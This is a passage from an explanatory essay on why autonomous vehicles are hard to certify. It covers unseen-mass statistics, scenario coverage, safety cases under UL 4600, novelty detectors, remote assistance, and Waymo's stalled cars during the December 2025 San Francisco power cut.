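The algebra confirms this. If a kind has probability p, the chance that it is absent from n observations is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the expected unseen mass is the sum of p(1 − p)ⁿ over all kinds. The expected value of f₁/n is the sum of p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which is almost the same. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) notes that the difference shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

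Suppose a fleet logs 1,000,000 encounters with objects and other road users, and 120 kinds appear exactly once. The estimated chance that the next encounter is of a new kind is 120 / 1,000,000 = 0.00012, or about one in 8,300. At that rate, a shuttle with 400 encounters a day would meet something new roughly every three weeks. Chance variation in the count of 120 could by itself move the estimate by nearly a fifth either way.

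*How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) explains that ordinary frequencies give unseen kinds a probability of zero because they spread all the probability over the kinds in the sample. The Good-Turing estimate corrects this by estimating the total probability of the unseen kinds, but it does not identify them or show how many there are. A total probability of 0.00012 could consist of 1,200 kinds that each turn up once in ten million encounters, or of far more kinds that are rarer.

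### When to stop collecting scenarios

A team building a catalogue may want to know when it has recorded every type of scenario that matters. *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) treats this as a coupon collector's problem, the puzzle of how many packets it takes to complete a set of football stickers. Each scenario met on the road is a packet, and its type is the sticker inside.

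The team first works out how often each known scenario type occurs in its recordings. It then adds a hypothetical undiscovered type with a chosen probability, p_new, and scales the other probabilities down to make room. A computer draws scenarios at random until every type has appeared, repeats this many times, and finds how many draws are enough in, say, 95% of runs. If the team has already recorded more scenarios than that and found no such new type, it can stop recording.

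With the probability of a hypothetical new type, p_new, set at one in 1,000, a list of 15 highway types required 2,991 scenarios and a list of 45 types required 3,001. Both figures are close to 3/p_new, as in the rule of three, because waiting for the rarest type takes most of the time and the others turn up along the way. The number of known types matters only when some of them are about as rare as the hypothetical one or rarer. A list of 30 city types, half of them very rare, required 46,007 scenarios.

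In their main example, Hauer and colleagues have 50,000 recorded scenarios of 45 types. If a missing type has a probability of one in 10,000, 99% confidence requires 46,561 scenarios, so the team may stop collecting. If the probability is one in 100,000, the requirement rises to 512,982, so the team must continue. The calculation would be cleaner if the team fixed its list of types first and then recorded 50,000 fresh scenarios. If none of these belonged to a new type, the rule of three would limit the combined probability of all missing types to about 0.00006, whereas the published criterion covers one hypothetical type at a time.

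Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, applied the rule to drone recordings of German motorways, using a neural network to sort the scenarios into 64, 128 or 253 categories. For a hypothetical category that makes up one in 1,000 scenarios, the number of scenarios required was 3,853 with 64 categories, 29,986 with 128 and 35,773 with 253. The training set held 9,841 scenarios, which was more than enough with 64 categories but only about a third of the number required with 128.

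Roßberg and colleagues say this contradicts the earlier finding that the number of types makes no difference. The conflict is smaller than it sounds, because finer sorting produced rarer categories, and rare categories had already raised the requirement in the 2019 city example. When they set the hypothetical category's frequency at one in 100,000, all three lists needed about 300,000 scenarios. They had also balanced the data so that staying in lane, changing left and changing right were about equally common, which means the frequencies don't represent real traffic. More importantly, they know of no reliable way to choose the right number of categories.

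### Surprises and the heavy tail

Koopman's surprise arrival rate can be measured without a complete list of situation types. *Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)* (2020) defines a surprise as a gap in the requirements or something in the environment that the designers didn't know about. An ordinary software bug doesn't count, because the designers knew what the system should do. Each time a safety driver takes over or the system disengages, analysts must decide whether the cause was a surprise or an ordinary bug. They then track surprises per hour or per mile. If surprises still arrive every hour at the end of testing, they will probably arrive about as often after launch.

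The idea comes from software reliability growth modelling, in which engineers plot how many bugs they find each week and extend the curve. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, warn that such models can occasionally be seriously wrong even for a system they usually fit, and are especially troublesome for highly reliable software. A falling curve is encouraging, but the remaining risk depends on how many rare surprises have not yet been found.

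Two imaginary fleets show how large the difference can be. In both, engineers permanently fix each type of hazard the first time they see it.

| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Types of hazard | 10 | 100,000 |
| Each type occurs once per | 1 million miles | 10 billion miles |
| Any hazard occurs, at first, once per | 100,000 miles | 100,000 miles |
| Types seen after 10 million miles | almost certainly all 10 | about 100 |
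| Share of the original risk left | about 0.005% | 99.9% |

A type stays hidden with probability e^(−m), where m is its expected number of appearances. In 10 million miles, m is 10 for each of Fleet A's types and 0.001 for each of Fleet B's. Fleet B's engineers have made ten times as many fixes as Fleet A's, but its hazards still occur once per 100,100 miles, compared with once per 100,000 before. Halving Fleet B's risk would take nearly 7 billion miles.

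Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, gives a similar example in which a billion miles of testing lengthen the interval between surprises only from 1 million miles to 1.01 million. He calls this limit the heavy-tail ceiling. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, he says it could prevent a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing from ever achieving acceptable safety. He presents this as a possibility, and his slide on the real world has a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution".

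There is a precedent in software. In a study of large IBM systems cited by Zhao and colleagues, Adams found that more than 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation. Removing one of these faults makes almost no difference to reliability.

*Why learning from data gets harder in the tail*, by Mobileye, which develops driving systems, treats this problem mathematically for machine learning. For a constructed problem, the error falls no faster than T^(−(β−1)/(2β)), where T is the amount of data and a smaller β means a heavier tail. At that rate, halving the error takes 16 times as much data when β = 2 and about 1,000 times as much when β = 1.25. The value of β for road hazards has to be estimated separately from data.

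A developer can tell fairly early which fleet its own resembles if it keeps logging encounters with hazards it has already fixed. Each fleet then logs about 100 encounters in 10 million miles. Fleet A's log shows the same ten types repeatedly, while nearly all the types in Fleet B's log appear once. By the Good-Turing estimate, almost none of Fleet A's future encounters will involve new types of hazard, while almost all of Fleet B's will.

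Fleet B's remaining risk also depends on how many types of hazard each fix covers. If a fix for the marquee also teaches the system to handle tarpaulins, fallen banners and collapsed tents, it removes several types at once. Suppose Fleet B's hazards formed 100 families of 1,000 related types, and each fix covered a whole family. The same 10 million miles would then remove about 63% of the risk. The heavy-tail argument therefore applies most strongly to systems that learn each hazard separately.

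### Judgements behind the counts

The estimate depends on what the analyst counts as one kind. An analyst could file the marquee under "loose fabric" with a dozen tarpaulins, or give it a category of its own. If the team in the Good-Turing example merged half of its 120 one-off kinds into kinds already common in the log, the estimate would fall from 0.00012 to 0.00006 without any change in how the vehicles drove. A company under pressure to launch would have a reason to prefer broad categories.

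Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) show in *Blind-Spot Mass* how much this matters outside driving. They extend the unseen mass to a "blind-spot mass" that covers every state with fewer than τ examples. In data from wearable motion sensors, they started with 14 activities as states, then split these by sensor tilt and intensity of movement into 44 and then 78. The blind-spot mass rose with each split. With much finer states, about 95% of it lay in states with fewer than five examples.

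They found the same 95% in records of 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code, and take the match as evidence that the method is general. This is weak evidence because spreading 275 admissions over many codes leaves most codes with few examples. Their calculations also use raw sample shares, which give no weight to states never seen, so a full Good-Turing calculation would give the same figure or a higher one. The experiment does show that an estimate of unseen mass means little without the list of categories used to calculate it. A developer could settle that list before counting, and report the result for both broad and narrow categories.

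The methods also assume that future encounters come from the same mix as past ones. Hauer and colleagues point out that collecting more data in flat country is unlikely to reveal mountain scenarios. New roads, seasons and vehicles change the mix even in one town, so the surprise rate may level off above zero however long the fleet drives. Encounters may not be independent either. One storm can add fifty flooded streets to the log in an afternoon, and the team learns much less from these than it would from fifty floods in different years.

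The record includes only the surprises that somebody notices. A shuttle might roll over the marquee and miss the pole by chance, and the log would show an uneventful trip. If staff notice one surprise in five, a record with none supports an upper bound of 15/n, not 3/n. *Surprise Metrics* therefore recommends investigating near misses and odd behaviour that did no harm. Deaths seldom go unnoticed, so the mileage bound is harder to distort, but it takes much longer to obtain.

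Finally, frequency is a poor guide to severity. In the unseen mass, a new design of litter bin counts as much as a new way for a child to be hidden from view. Pal and colleagues define a version of the unseen mass that multiplies the probability of each state by a weight for its consequences, but engineers have to guess the weight for states that nobody has seen. They can at least check how severe the recent novelties were. If 1% of those could have injured someone, and future novelties resemble them, the fleet in the example would meet about 1.2 new kinds of potentially injurious situation per million encounters.

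### How much a catalogue covers

Coverage measures compare the catalogue with a description of the operational design domain or with recorded driving. In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) propose one measure for the design domain and three for recorded driving. For the design domain, they tag each scenario with labels such as "slower vehicle" or "vehicle on the left" and check whether every tag appears often enough in every category. For the recordings, they measure the share of moments, and of nearby vehicles, that belong to at least one scenario.

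They tested this on the same German motorway recordings, with more than 200,000 scenarios in ten categories. Every tag appeared at least ten times in every category, which is full coverage at that threshold. Yet only about 75% of the moments belonged to any scenario. In the rest, no other vehicle was present or none was doing anything on the list. Adding a category for moments with no vehicle ahead would bring the figure to 100%.

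This helps find gaps in a catalogue, but the last step shows how easily a broad label can hide one. A marquee on the road with no car ahead would fall under the new category and count as covered. De Gelder and colleagues leave completeness, meaning whether the recordings and scenarios are missing anything, to future research.

*SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) made the labelling faster. It used 90,000 short scenes from the fleet of Nuro, a self-driving company. A largely automatic tool labelled 10,000 of them for 68 types of traffic conflict. A vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, learned from these and labelled the rest. A smaller network then learned to predict the labels from data that the car's perception system had already computed. This network took 7.3 seconds per scene, compared with 69.4 for the vision-language model and 10 to 15 minutes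 for a person. Its F1 score, which balances missed conflicts against false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was 0.80.

That accuracy would be too low for a Good-Turing estimate, though it may be enough to show that a dataset contains few head-on conflicts. With one wrong label per thousand, a log of a million encounters would contain 1,000 errors, which could easily obscure a true count of 120 kinds seen only once. The 68 types also come from a study of human drivers, so a conflict unique to automated vehicles may have no label.

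### Testing by miles and testing by scenarios

Covering every category still does not tell a regulator how often the system will fail. *Defining Required and Feasible Test Coverage for Scenario-Based Validation* proposes to link the two by converting the required test distance into an equivalent number of scenarios. Zhao and colleagues instead define a probability of failure per scenario, for a scenario drawn at random with the frequencies of real operation. If a catalogue divides driving into types, and type i makes up a share Opᵢ of operation and causes failure with probability θᵢ, the overall probability is

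θ = Σ θᵢ Opᵢ

Suppose cut-ins make up 5% of scenarios and the system fails in one of every 1,000 of them. Pedestrian crossings make up 2%, with two failures per 1,000, and nearly all the rest have one failure per 100,000. The total failure rate is then about 0.0001, or one failure in 10,000 scenarios. This total is complete only if the types cover everything that happens. In the earlier example, the unseen mass was 0.00012. If the system fails in 30% of new situations, they add 0.000036, which raises the total by more than a third. If it always fails in them, the total more than doubles.

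The formula also shows why a plain pass rate can mislead. Testers often choose the most dangerous versions of a scenario, so they must correct for this, for example with importance sampling, before estimating θ.

Zhao and colleagues then ask whether driving at random or testing a list of scenarios removes more risk. They assume a single fault that testers fix completely once they see it. If a random scenario has probability q of exposing the fault, the expected failure probability after t random tests is q(1 − q)ᵗ. With a list, testers divide the t tests among the scenario types, and the remaining risk depends on how many tests go to the type that contains the fault.

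Neither random testing nor testing from a list is better in general. With 10,000 tests, random testing samples from ordinary driving, while a list of 100 types of situation gives each type 100 tests. If a fault affects 5% of cases in a type that makes up 0.1% of driving, random testing has a 61% chance of missing it, compared with 0.6% for the list. If the fault affects 0.5% of cases in a type that makes up 20% of driving, random testing will almost certainly find it, but the list has a 61% chance of missing it. Only random testing has any chance, even a small one, of finding a hazard outside the list. The model also assumes that fixes introduce no new faults, which is optimistic for software that companies update often.

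Most tests from a list take place in simulation, so Zhao and colleagues propose a measure called Risk Estimation Fidelity. Testers estimate the failure probability once from real driving (θ̂ᵣ) and once from simulation (θ̂ₛ). The simulator passes if

Pr(|θ̂ₛ − θ̂ᵣ| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − α

where ε is the largest acceptable difference and 1 − α the required confidence. In their invented example, 500 scenarios on the road produce 17 near misses, a rate of 3.4%, and 2,000 simulated ones produce 45, or 2.25%. For a tolerance of two percentage points the confidence is only 83%, short of the required 95%. Doubling the simulated tests raises it to 91%. After improvements the simulator gives 58 near misses in 2,000 and just passes.

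The testers then run 50,000 simulated scenarios and find a rate of 2.83%, with very little sampling error. After allowing for the two-point tolerance, they can say with 90% confidence that the real rate is between 0.7% and 5.0%. The original 500 road scenarios alone give a range of about 2.1% to 4.7% at the same confidence. In this example, adding simulation makes the estimate less precise, and certifying a tighter tolerance would require more road data.

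Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that similar totals can be made up of different failures. A simulator might produce too many near misses with cyclists and none with loose fabric, and still pass. The example also relies on an approximation that becomes inaccurate when failures are very rare, so a simulator that passes for near misses has not been shown to be accurate for deaths.

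## Why competence with the unfamiliar is hard to certify

An approval authority has to decide whether a vehicle may go on the road. An estimate of the risk outside the test catalogue helps, but it does not tell the authority whether the vehicle will cope there. The argument that this competence is unusually hard to certify, perhaps harder than anything else about an autonomous system, has six premises:

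1. An authority that issues a certificate needs evidence that will still hold when the system is in use.
2. A test is evidence only about situations that resemble it in the ways that affect the system's behaviour.
3. In use, the system will meet situations that resemble none of its tests.
4. Together, these situations carry a risk too large to ignore.
5. Nobody can write a pass mark for a situation that nobody has described.
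6. A new test stops being new once the developers have seen it.

If the first four premises are true, a system can pass every test and still carry a substantial risk that the authority has no evidence about. The last two premises are obstacles to solving this by testing the system on unfamiliar situations, because a tester has to describe a situation before setting a pass mark, and developers who learn of the test can train for it. The conclusion is that no fixed set of tests is enough, which leaves open whether some other kind of evidence would be.

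### Braking distances and sensor failures

A bus's braking distance depends on a handful of quantities, mainly its speed, brakes, tyres and load and the grip of the road. Engineers know how these combine, so a test at 50 km/h on a wet road is good evidence about braking at 40 km/h on the same road. They can also account for oil or ice that surprises the driver, because it only lowers the grip. The pass mark is a number of metres. Unless they cheat, developers who know the test in advance can use that knowledge only to build better brakes.

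Sensor reliability is a little closer to the problem of unfamiliar situations. A manufacturer can shake and heat a few hundred lidar units and count the failures, yet overlook a cleaning fluid that clouds the cover. Even then, a unit has failed if it gives no reading or one outside its tolerance, whatever the cause. Nobody has a comparable definition of failure for an autonomous system's response to an unfamiliar object such as a marquee.

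Competence with the unfamiliar is therefore harder to certify than either of these. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) argues that AI systems cannot be expected to reach the level of assurance that mathematical methods such as formal verification give to traditional safety-critical systems.

Competence with the unfamiliar is among the hardest properties to certify, but nobody has a common scale for ranking such properties, so we can't say it is the hardest. Security against attackers may be harder, because an attacker studies the system and deliberately looks for whatever the testers left out, while natural events like gusts of wind occur regardless of what was tested.

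### Replies to the argument

If engineers know how a system works, a test can be evidence about a real event that looks different from it. Suppose the shuttle brakes for anything that its lidar finds more than 20 cm above the road. A test with a dustbin is then also evidence about a heaving marquee, because the rule depends only on height. This reasoning works well for simple sensors and hand-written rules, but less well for a learned network, since nobody knows exactly which features of the dustbin made it respond. Even the lidar rule would miss the canvas where it lies flat over the pole. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with mathematical models, where the simplifications that make a system possible to analyse also make it uncertain how far the results apply in real use.

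A manufacturer can reduce the number of unfamiliar situations by narrowing the operational design domain (ODD). A shuttle on a fenced route at 15 km/h will meet fewer of them than a city taxi, and most will do less harm. This is probably the most dependable remedy, but it is incomplete. *A Systematic Review of Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues, 2024) points out that novel situations also occur inside a well-specified ODD, and mentions e-scooters, which were novel when they first appeared on the streets.

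Koopman and Widen (2024) observe in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that safety engineers have usually relied on human operators to keep a system inside its domain, as when a pilot decides not to fly in extreme weather. A driverless vehicle has to do this alone, and to cope when an unforeseen event suddenly pushes it out of its domain, which is itself an unfamiliar situation.

The risk outside the tests may also be smaller than the argument assumes. Robotaxis meet unfamiliar situations every day, and any crashes that result are part of their record. *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (Tsipursky, 2026) cites an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study in which Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers. This is good evidence that unfamiliar situations do not cancel out the cars' other advantages. But crash counts leave out incidents such as blocking an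 ambulance or illegally passing a school bus. They are also much weaker evidence about deaths, and a new manufacturer has no crash record to examine.

An examiner could apply general rules, such as keeping a safe distance and not hitting anything, to a marquee lying on the road, a loose horse or something that nobody has imagined yet. These rules cover many cases, but they are not a sufficient pass mark for the shuttle, because a car that never moves obeys them, and so does one that stops in front of an ambulance. Rules can also conflict, as when an officer waves traffic through a red light. To decide which rule takes priority, someone must describe the situation, which general rules were supposed to make unnecessary. "Do not hit anything" also depends on what counts as a thing, since a driver may reasonably run over a paper bag but not over canvas that could hide a pole.

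A simple remedy for the last premise is to keep some tests secret and replace them after use. Rahmani and colleagues quote an earlier definition by Koopman and others, under which an edge case stops being one once engineers have identified and handled it. Hidden tests avoid this problem as long as they stay hidden. They measure how the system handles situations that are new to its developers, but they can't include situations that the testers haven't thought of either.

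### Safety cases and UL 4600

Perhaps an authority could approve a system before all the evidence is available, on the strength of a safety case that the manufacturer must keep checking against experience on the road. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products from the American safety organisation UL, takes this approach. It covers driverless cars, mining and farm machinery and light drones, and its third edition added trucks in March 2023, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023).

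A safety case is structured as a tree of claims. For the shuttle, the top claim might be that it is acceptably safe on its route. A claim below it might be that the shuttle stops for large objects it cannot identify, with track tests and simulations as evidence. UL 4600 lists the topics that the tree has to address, including risk analysis, testing, software tools and the whole life of the product. According to the standard's scope, as reproduced by GlobalSpec, these lists are not exhaustive and meeting the requirements may not be sufficient.

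Safety performance indicators link the claims in a safety argument to what happens on the road. An indicator is a measurement with a threshold, attached to a particular claim. The shuttle's operator might count how often the shuttle drives over an unidentified object, and set a limit of one such event per 100,000 km. If the rate exceeds the limit, the claim is false and the operator has to act. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) lists possible responses, including lower speeds, a smaller operating area, new training data and, in an extreme case, grounding the fleet.

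Some indicators count harm that has already happened, such as collisions. Others are meant to give early warning, such as unexpected activations of a fail-safe. UL 4600 does not allow companies to rely only on indicators of past harm. It also requires them to record which version of the system each measurement came from, and to consider whether a software update calls for different indicators. These requirements partly address the concern that every update makes the old evidence worthless.

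Ratiu and colleagues, several of whom work for Volkswagen companies, also looked for weaknesses in this scheme. An indicator can stay within its limit while the claim is false, because it catches only some of the ways the claim can fail. A safety case is too large for engineers to attach an indicator to every claim. Warnings may come too late to prevent harm, or engineers may not find the cause in time. In an open and changing world, perhaps no set of indicators is sufficient. They propose a second layer of indicators to monitor the first, for example by recording every loss that occurred without a warning from a lower-level indicator. If the shuttle hit the marquee's pole while all its indicators were within their limits, the operator would learn that the indicators had a gap, but only after the accident.

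Field feedback therefore reduces the need for complete evidence in advance, but only by exposing the public to some risk. UL's *Intent and key principles* explains that UL 4600 defines no pass/fail criteria for safety and sets no acceptable level of risk, so the people who write the safety case have to set both. An assessor can then judge whether their argument is complete and honest. That judgment is useful, but a favourable one means that the company has a well-supported argument about unfamiliar situations, not that anyone has measured the system's ability to handle them.

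### Recognising the unfamiliar

A more ambitious reply is that the system doesn't need to master unfamiliar situations, as long as it recognises them and falls back on something safe. When the shuttle meets a marquee, it only has to detect that the thing ahead is unlike anything it knows, stop short of it and ask a person. Testers would then have one skill to certify instead of an endless list, and the pass mark would be the same in every situation. Tsipursky wants regulators to ask for evidence that a vehicle recognises situations outside its normal playbook, takes a safe default action and lets authorised people intervene.

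Engineers call the recognition step novelty detection or out-of-distribution detection. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, use road signs to show that it has to catch several kinds of cases. A Chinese sign is outside the ODD of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign is inside the ODD but may appear in too few training images for the network to learn it. A third sign may appear in enough images, but the network fails to learn it because of how engineers set up the training. A detector that only checks the limits of the ODD will miss the rare sign. One that checks for a lack of similar training data may catch the rare sign but miss the badly learned one.

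The simplest detectors use the network's own uncertainty. A network that classifies objects gives each known class a score z, and usually converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula:

p(class k) = e^(z_k) / Σ e^(z_j)

The detector raises an alarm if the highest probability is low. But the network divides all the probability among the classes it knows, which may not include "marquee". If the flat canvas scores 6 for road, 1 for vehicle and 0 for pedestrian, the formula gives road a probability of 99%, so the detector raises no alarm. Hodge and colleagues note that networks which label every pixel of an image give confident answers for unknown objects, and Koopman considers over-confidence on edge cases a general tendency of machine learning.

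Other detectors measure how far a new input lies from the training data. They usually compare the features that a network has extracted from the image, not the raw pixels. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance D, where

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the list of features for the new input, μ is their average over the training data, and Σ is a matrix that describes how the features vary, separately and together. With a single feature, D is the number of standard deviations from the average. A difference of one metre therefore gives a small D if the feature often varies by ten metres, and a large D if it hardly varies.

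*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) notes that the Mahalanobis distance works best when the training data form one roughly oval cloud, and that it depends on a good estimate of the covariance matrix Σ. In *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026), the measure identified 100% of the novel cases in a test on an inspection robot but was prone to overfitting the data used to calibrate it. A perfect score may therefore not carry over to another site. *Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that the measure often misses new inputs that resemble familiar ones. Koopman's example of a road worker with a stop sign on a loose pole is such an input, because the picture is ordinary and only the right response is unusual.

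Developers can also train several models on different samples of the data and watch for disagreement. If one model predicts that the canvas will stay put, another predicts that it will slide left and a third identifies it as a lorry, that is a reason for the vehicle to drive cautiously. *OOD-RL-Bench* warns that such disagreement is not by itself a calibrated probability, so twice as much disagreement doesn't mean that an error is twice as likely. The models may also all be wrong in the same way, especially if none of their samples included loose fabric.

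A detector can instead look for signs that the driving system is about to fail, whether or not the scene is novel. In *SRP*, Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026) did this for three end-to-end learned driving systems. They left the systems unchanged and fed their internal representations of other road users, the vehicle itself and the map into a small linear model, which produced a risk score. They trained this model on simulated drives to recognise the last two seconds before a collision, a missed red light or stop sign, or a departure from the route.

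The researchers set the alarm threshold so that at most 5% of the moments with no failure close ahead produced an alarm. The monitor gave warning before 50% of failures in one driving system and just over 70% in the other two. The average lead time was 0.7 to 1.2 seconds with missed failures counted as zero, or about 1.4 to 1.7 seconds for the failures it caught. These figures are slightly optimistic because the researchers chose the thresholds on the test routes. With thresholds fixed in advance, a simpler monitor that checks whether successive plans are consistent caught 60% of failures in one of the driving systems, compared with 44% for the new monitor. On 220 new routes with fixed thresholds, the new monitor still caught 69% to 72% of failures, and on 20 routes from another benchmark it caught 50% to 68%.

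This is progress in anticipating failures, but it is far from good enough for a fallback. A 5% false alarm rate means about three minutes of alarm in every uneventful hour. If each alarm lasted ten seconds, a car averaging 25 mph would have about 720 of them per 1,000 miles. A warning of 1.5 seconds gives the car time to slow by perhaps 30 km/h with hard braking, but a remote operator would hardly have begun to look at the screen.

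### What a 99% detector leaves

Hodge and colleagues recommend that developers state a detector's target in numbers, as a false alarm rate at a given detection rate, and not simply ask for a "robust" detector. Suppose a fleet meets one novel hazard per 10,000 miles, its detector catches 99% of them, and it raises one false alarm per 1,000 miles. In a million miles:

| | Number |
|---|---|
| Novel hazards | 100 |
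| Detected | 99 |
| Missed | 1 |
| False alarms | 1,000 |
| All alarms | 1,099 |

The fleet therefore misses one novel hazard per million miles and has about 1.1 alarms per 1,000 miles. Only 9% of the alarms are real, so the staff who answer them will mostly see harmless scenes and may come to expect no hazard. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but increase misses.

Whether one miss per million miles is acceptable depends on the consequences of each miss. Human driving results in about one death per 100 million miles, and the fleet would reach that rate from misses alone if one in a hundred were fatal. A slow shuttle might stay well below that rate, but a car on a freeway might not.

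The detection rate is also much easier to check than the death rate, so in this respect the fallback argument does make certification easier. If a detector caught less than 99% of novel hazards, it would have less than a 5% chance of catching 299 in a row. At one hazard per 10,000 miles, the fleet would meet that many in about 3 million miles, roughly a hundredth of the distance needed for a comparable claim about deaths.

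Using a detector still depends on the original premises. The detector is usually a learned component too, with its own unfamiliar situations, and the 299 hazards used to test it have to be a fair sample of the ones it will meet. Artificial novelties that engineers paste into images may be easier to detect than real ones. Testers also have to find the detector's misses without relying on it, for example by having people review a random sample of uneventful driving. If the detector misses one hazard per million miles, they would have to review a lot of footage to find any misses.

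### Asking a person for help

After an alarm, current robotaxis often contact a remote assistant for instructions. Koopman thinks it will be a long time before robotaxis are viable for general use without this help, except in tightly constrained conditions. He gives four requirements for remote assistance to be safe.

The car has to recognize when it needs help, which is the detection problem again. The assistant then has to understand the situation, and the live picture may not show enough. The car may have passed a closed-road sign a quarter of a mile back, or a person lying on the ground may have tripped or been hit by the car, so the assistant might need to replay what happened before the request. The assistant also needs enough time and control to resolve the problem. Koopman estimates that understanding a complex scene can take tens of seconds or longer, while traffic keeps moving.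 Company policy may also prevent the assistant from moving the vehicle remotely. Finally, the company has to keep dangerous mistakes by assistants rare through training, qualification and monitoring, because the car often cannot correct them. If the car requests help because it cannot tell whether a light is red, it cannot detect a wrong answer. The assistant in Austin who told a Waymo car that a school bus had no active signals made this kind of mistake.

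Koopman claims that every automated-vehicle incident in the news is a failure of one of these conditions. That is true in a weak sense, since any error a car makes by itself can count as a failure to ask for help. The conditions are more useful as a checklist for approval, because a company can provide separate evidence for each. An examiner could measure how long assistants take to answer, or stage scenes with a misleading live view and count the errors.

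Smith, a legal scholar, notes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that if the car's software rejects every option the remote assistant suggests, the car will stay where it is, however well that person has understood the scene. Tsipursky wants limits on remote helpers, with defined powers, a log of what they authorise and a quick way to withdraw their authority.

### The San Francisco power cut

With the detector in the example, a fleet that drives two million miles a week would raise about 13 alarms an hour. If each took two minutes to answer, one person could handle the average load. But that person would fall behind when a single event caused alarms in hundreds of cars at once.

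On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company had designed its cars to treat dark signals as four-way stops, and that the cars crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. The cars sometimes asked a person for confirmation first, a precaution Waymo had introduced when its fleet was small. During the outage so many cars asked that a backlog built up, and cars waited in the road for answers. Waymo eventually paused the service.

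At a city hearing in March 2026, officials cited company data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, as Wang (2026) reports in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) gives a similar number but counts vehicles instead of stoppages, probably by mistake, since one car can stop several times. According to KQED, an emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold on Waymo's hotline for first responders. Waymo's staff or tow trucks retrieved cars 62 times, and first responders twice had to move a car themselves. A state law due to take effect in July 2026 requires companies to let first responders reach a person within 30 seconds.

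Waymo told the hearing that it had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles nationwide. If all 70 were on duty and took two minutes per answer, and 1,000 cars asked for help at once, the last car would wait almost half an hour. The company said it could add operators as demand rose and had improved its staffing for large incidents, but it gave no figures for the additional staff.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure, and that Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the cars began to have trouble. The distinction is useful, but the two are connected because the software decided how often the cars sent requests. Soon after the event, Smith suggested other possible causes, including a loss of wireless communication and poor systems for sorting and assigning requests. He also noticed robotaxis blocking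 each other, which staff have to free in the right order. Waymo's explanation fits the backlog, but Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out cellular networks, so lost communication may have contributed.

The situation was hardly novel for any single car, but the number of cars in it at the same time overwhelmed the fallback. An examiner who tests a detector and an assistant on one scene at a time would not find this weakness, even with thousands of scenes. A regulator can still test for it without predicting the cause. A company can generate 1,000 simultaneous requests in a drill, with half the phone network switched off, and measure how long the cars wait. Koopman asks for something similar in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), arguing that after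 the blackout, regulators should require proof that the company would handle an earthquake properly.

### When stopping is dangerous

A fallback can be no safer than the state it leaves the vehicle in. Smith objects to calling a robotaxi fully responsible for its own fallback if it simply pauses in an active traffic lane where a human driver would not. He thinks the car should either keep moving safely or reach a "minimal risk condition", and he has argued for years that the industry's definition of this term should include a minimum standard. The EU rule also requires the vehicle to stop in the safest possible place, which will rarely be the middle of a junction.

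Emergency services have the most experience with driverless cars that stop when or where they shouldn't. Koopman and Widen report that San Francisco's emergency responders first recorded 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, and the fire department later raised the number to 74. Nobody had definitively shown that any of these cases harmed anyone, but each delayed or distracted responders. After the power cut, a Waymo representative told a state regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). KQED reports that a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin on 1 March 2026. Tsipursky writes that NHTSA warned in July of a pattern of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other first responders.

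Stopping can also cause a crash, particularly on a fast road where the drivers behind don't expect it. The fleet in the example has 1,000 false alarms per million miles. If the cars braked to a halt each time, and one stop in 1,000 led to a collision, false alarms would cause one collision per million miles. The missed hazards could not cause more than that even if every one ended in a crash. Slowing down gently or pulling on to the shoulder would be safer, but the car must understand its surroundings well enough to know that there is a shoulder and that nobody is standing on it.

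Experiments with automatic safety layers show the same trade-off. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes software that monitors an existing driving system in simulation and intervenes with a recovery manoeuvre from a fixed library. On routes designed to test generalisation, the software nearly eliminated collisions with pedestrians and animals. In some cases, however, the car avoided a collision but then stayed stopped because it could not find an acceptable way round, most often where the gap was tight. The simulator counts this as an incomplete route, though a car stopped on a narrow street may block a fire engine.

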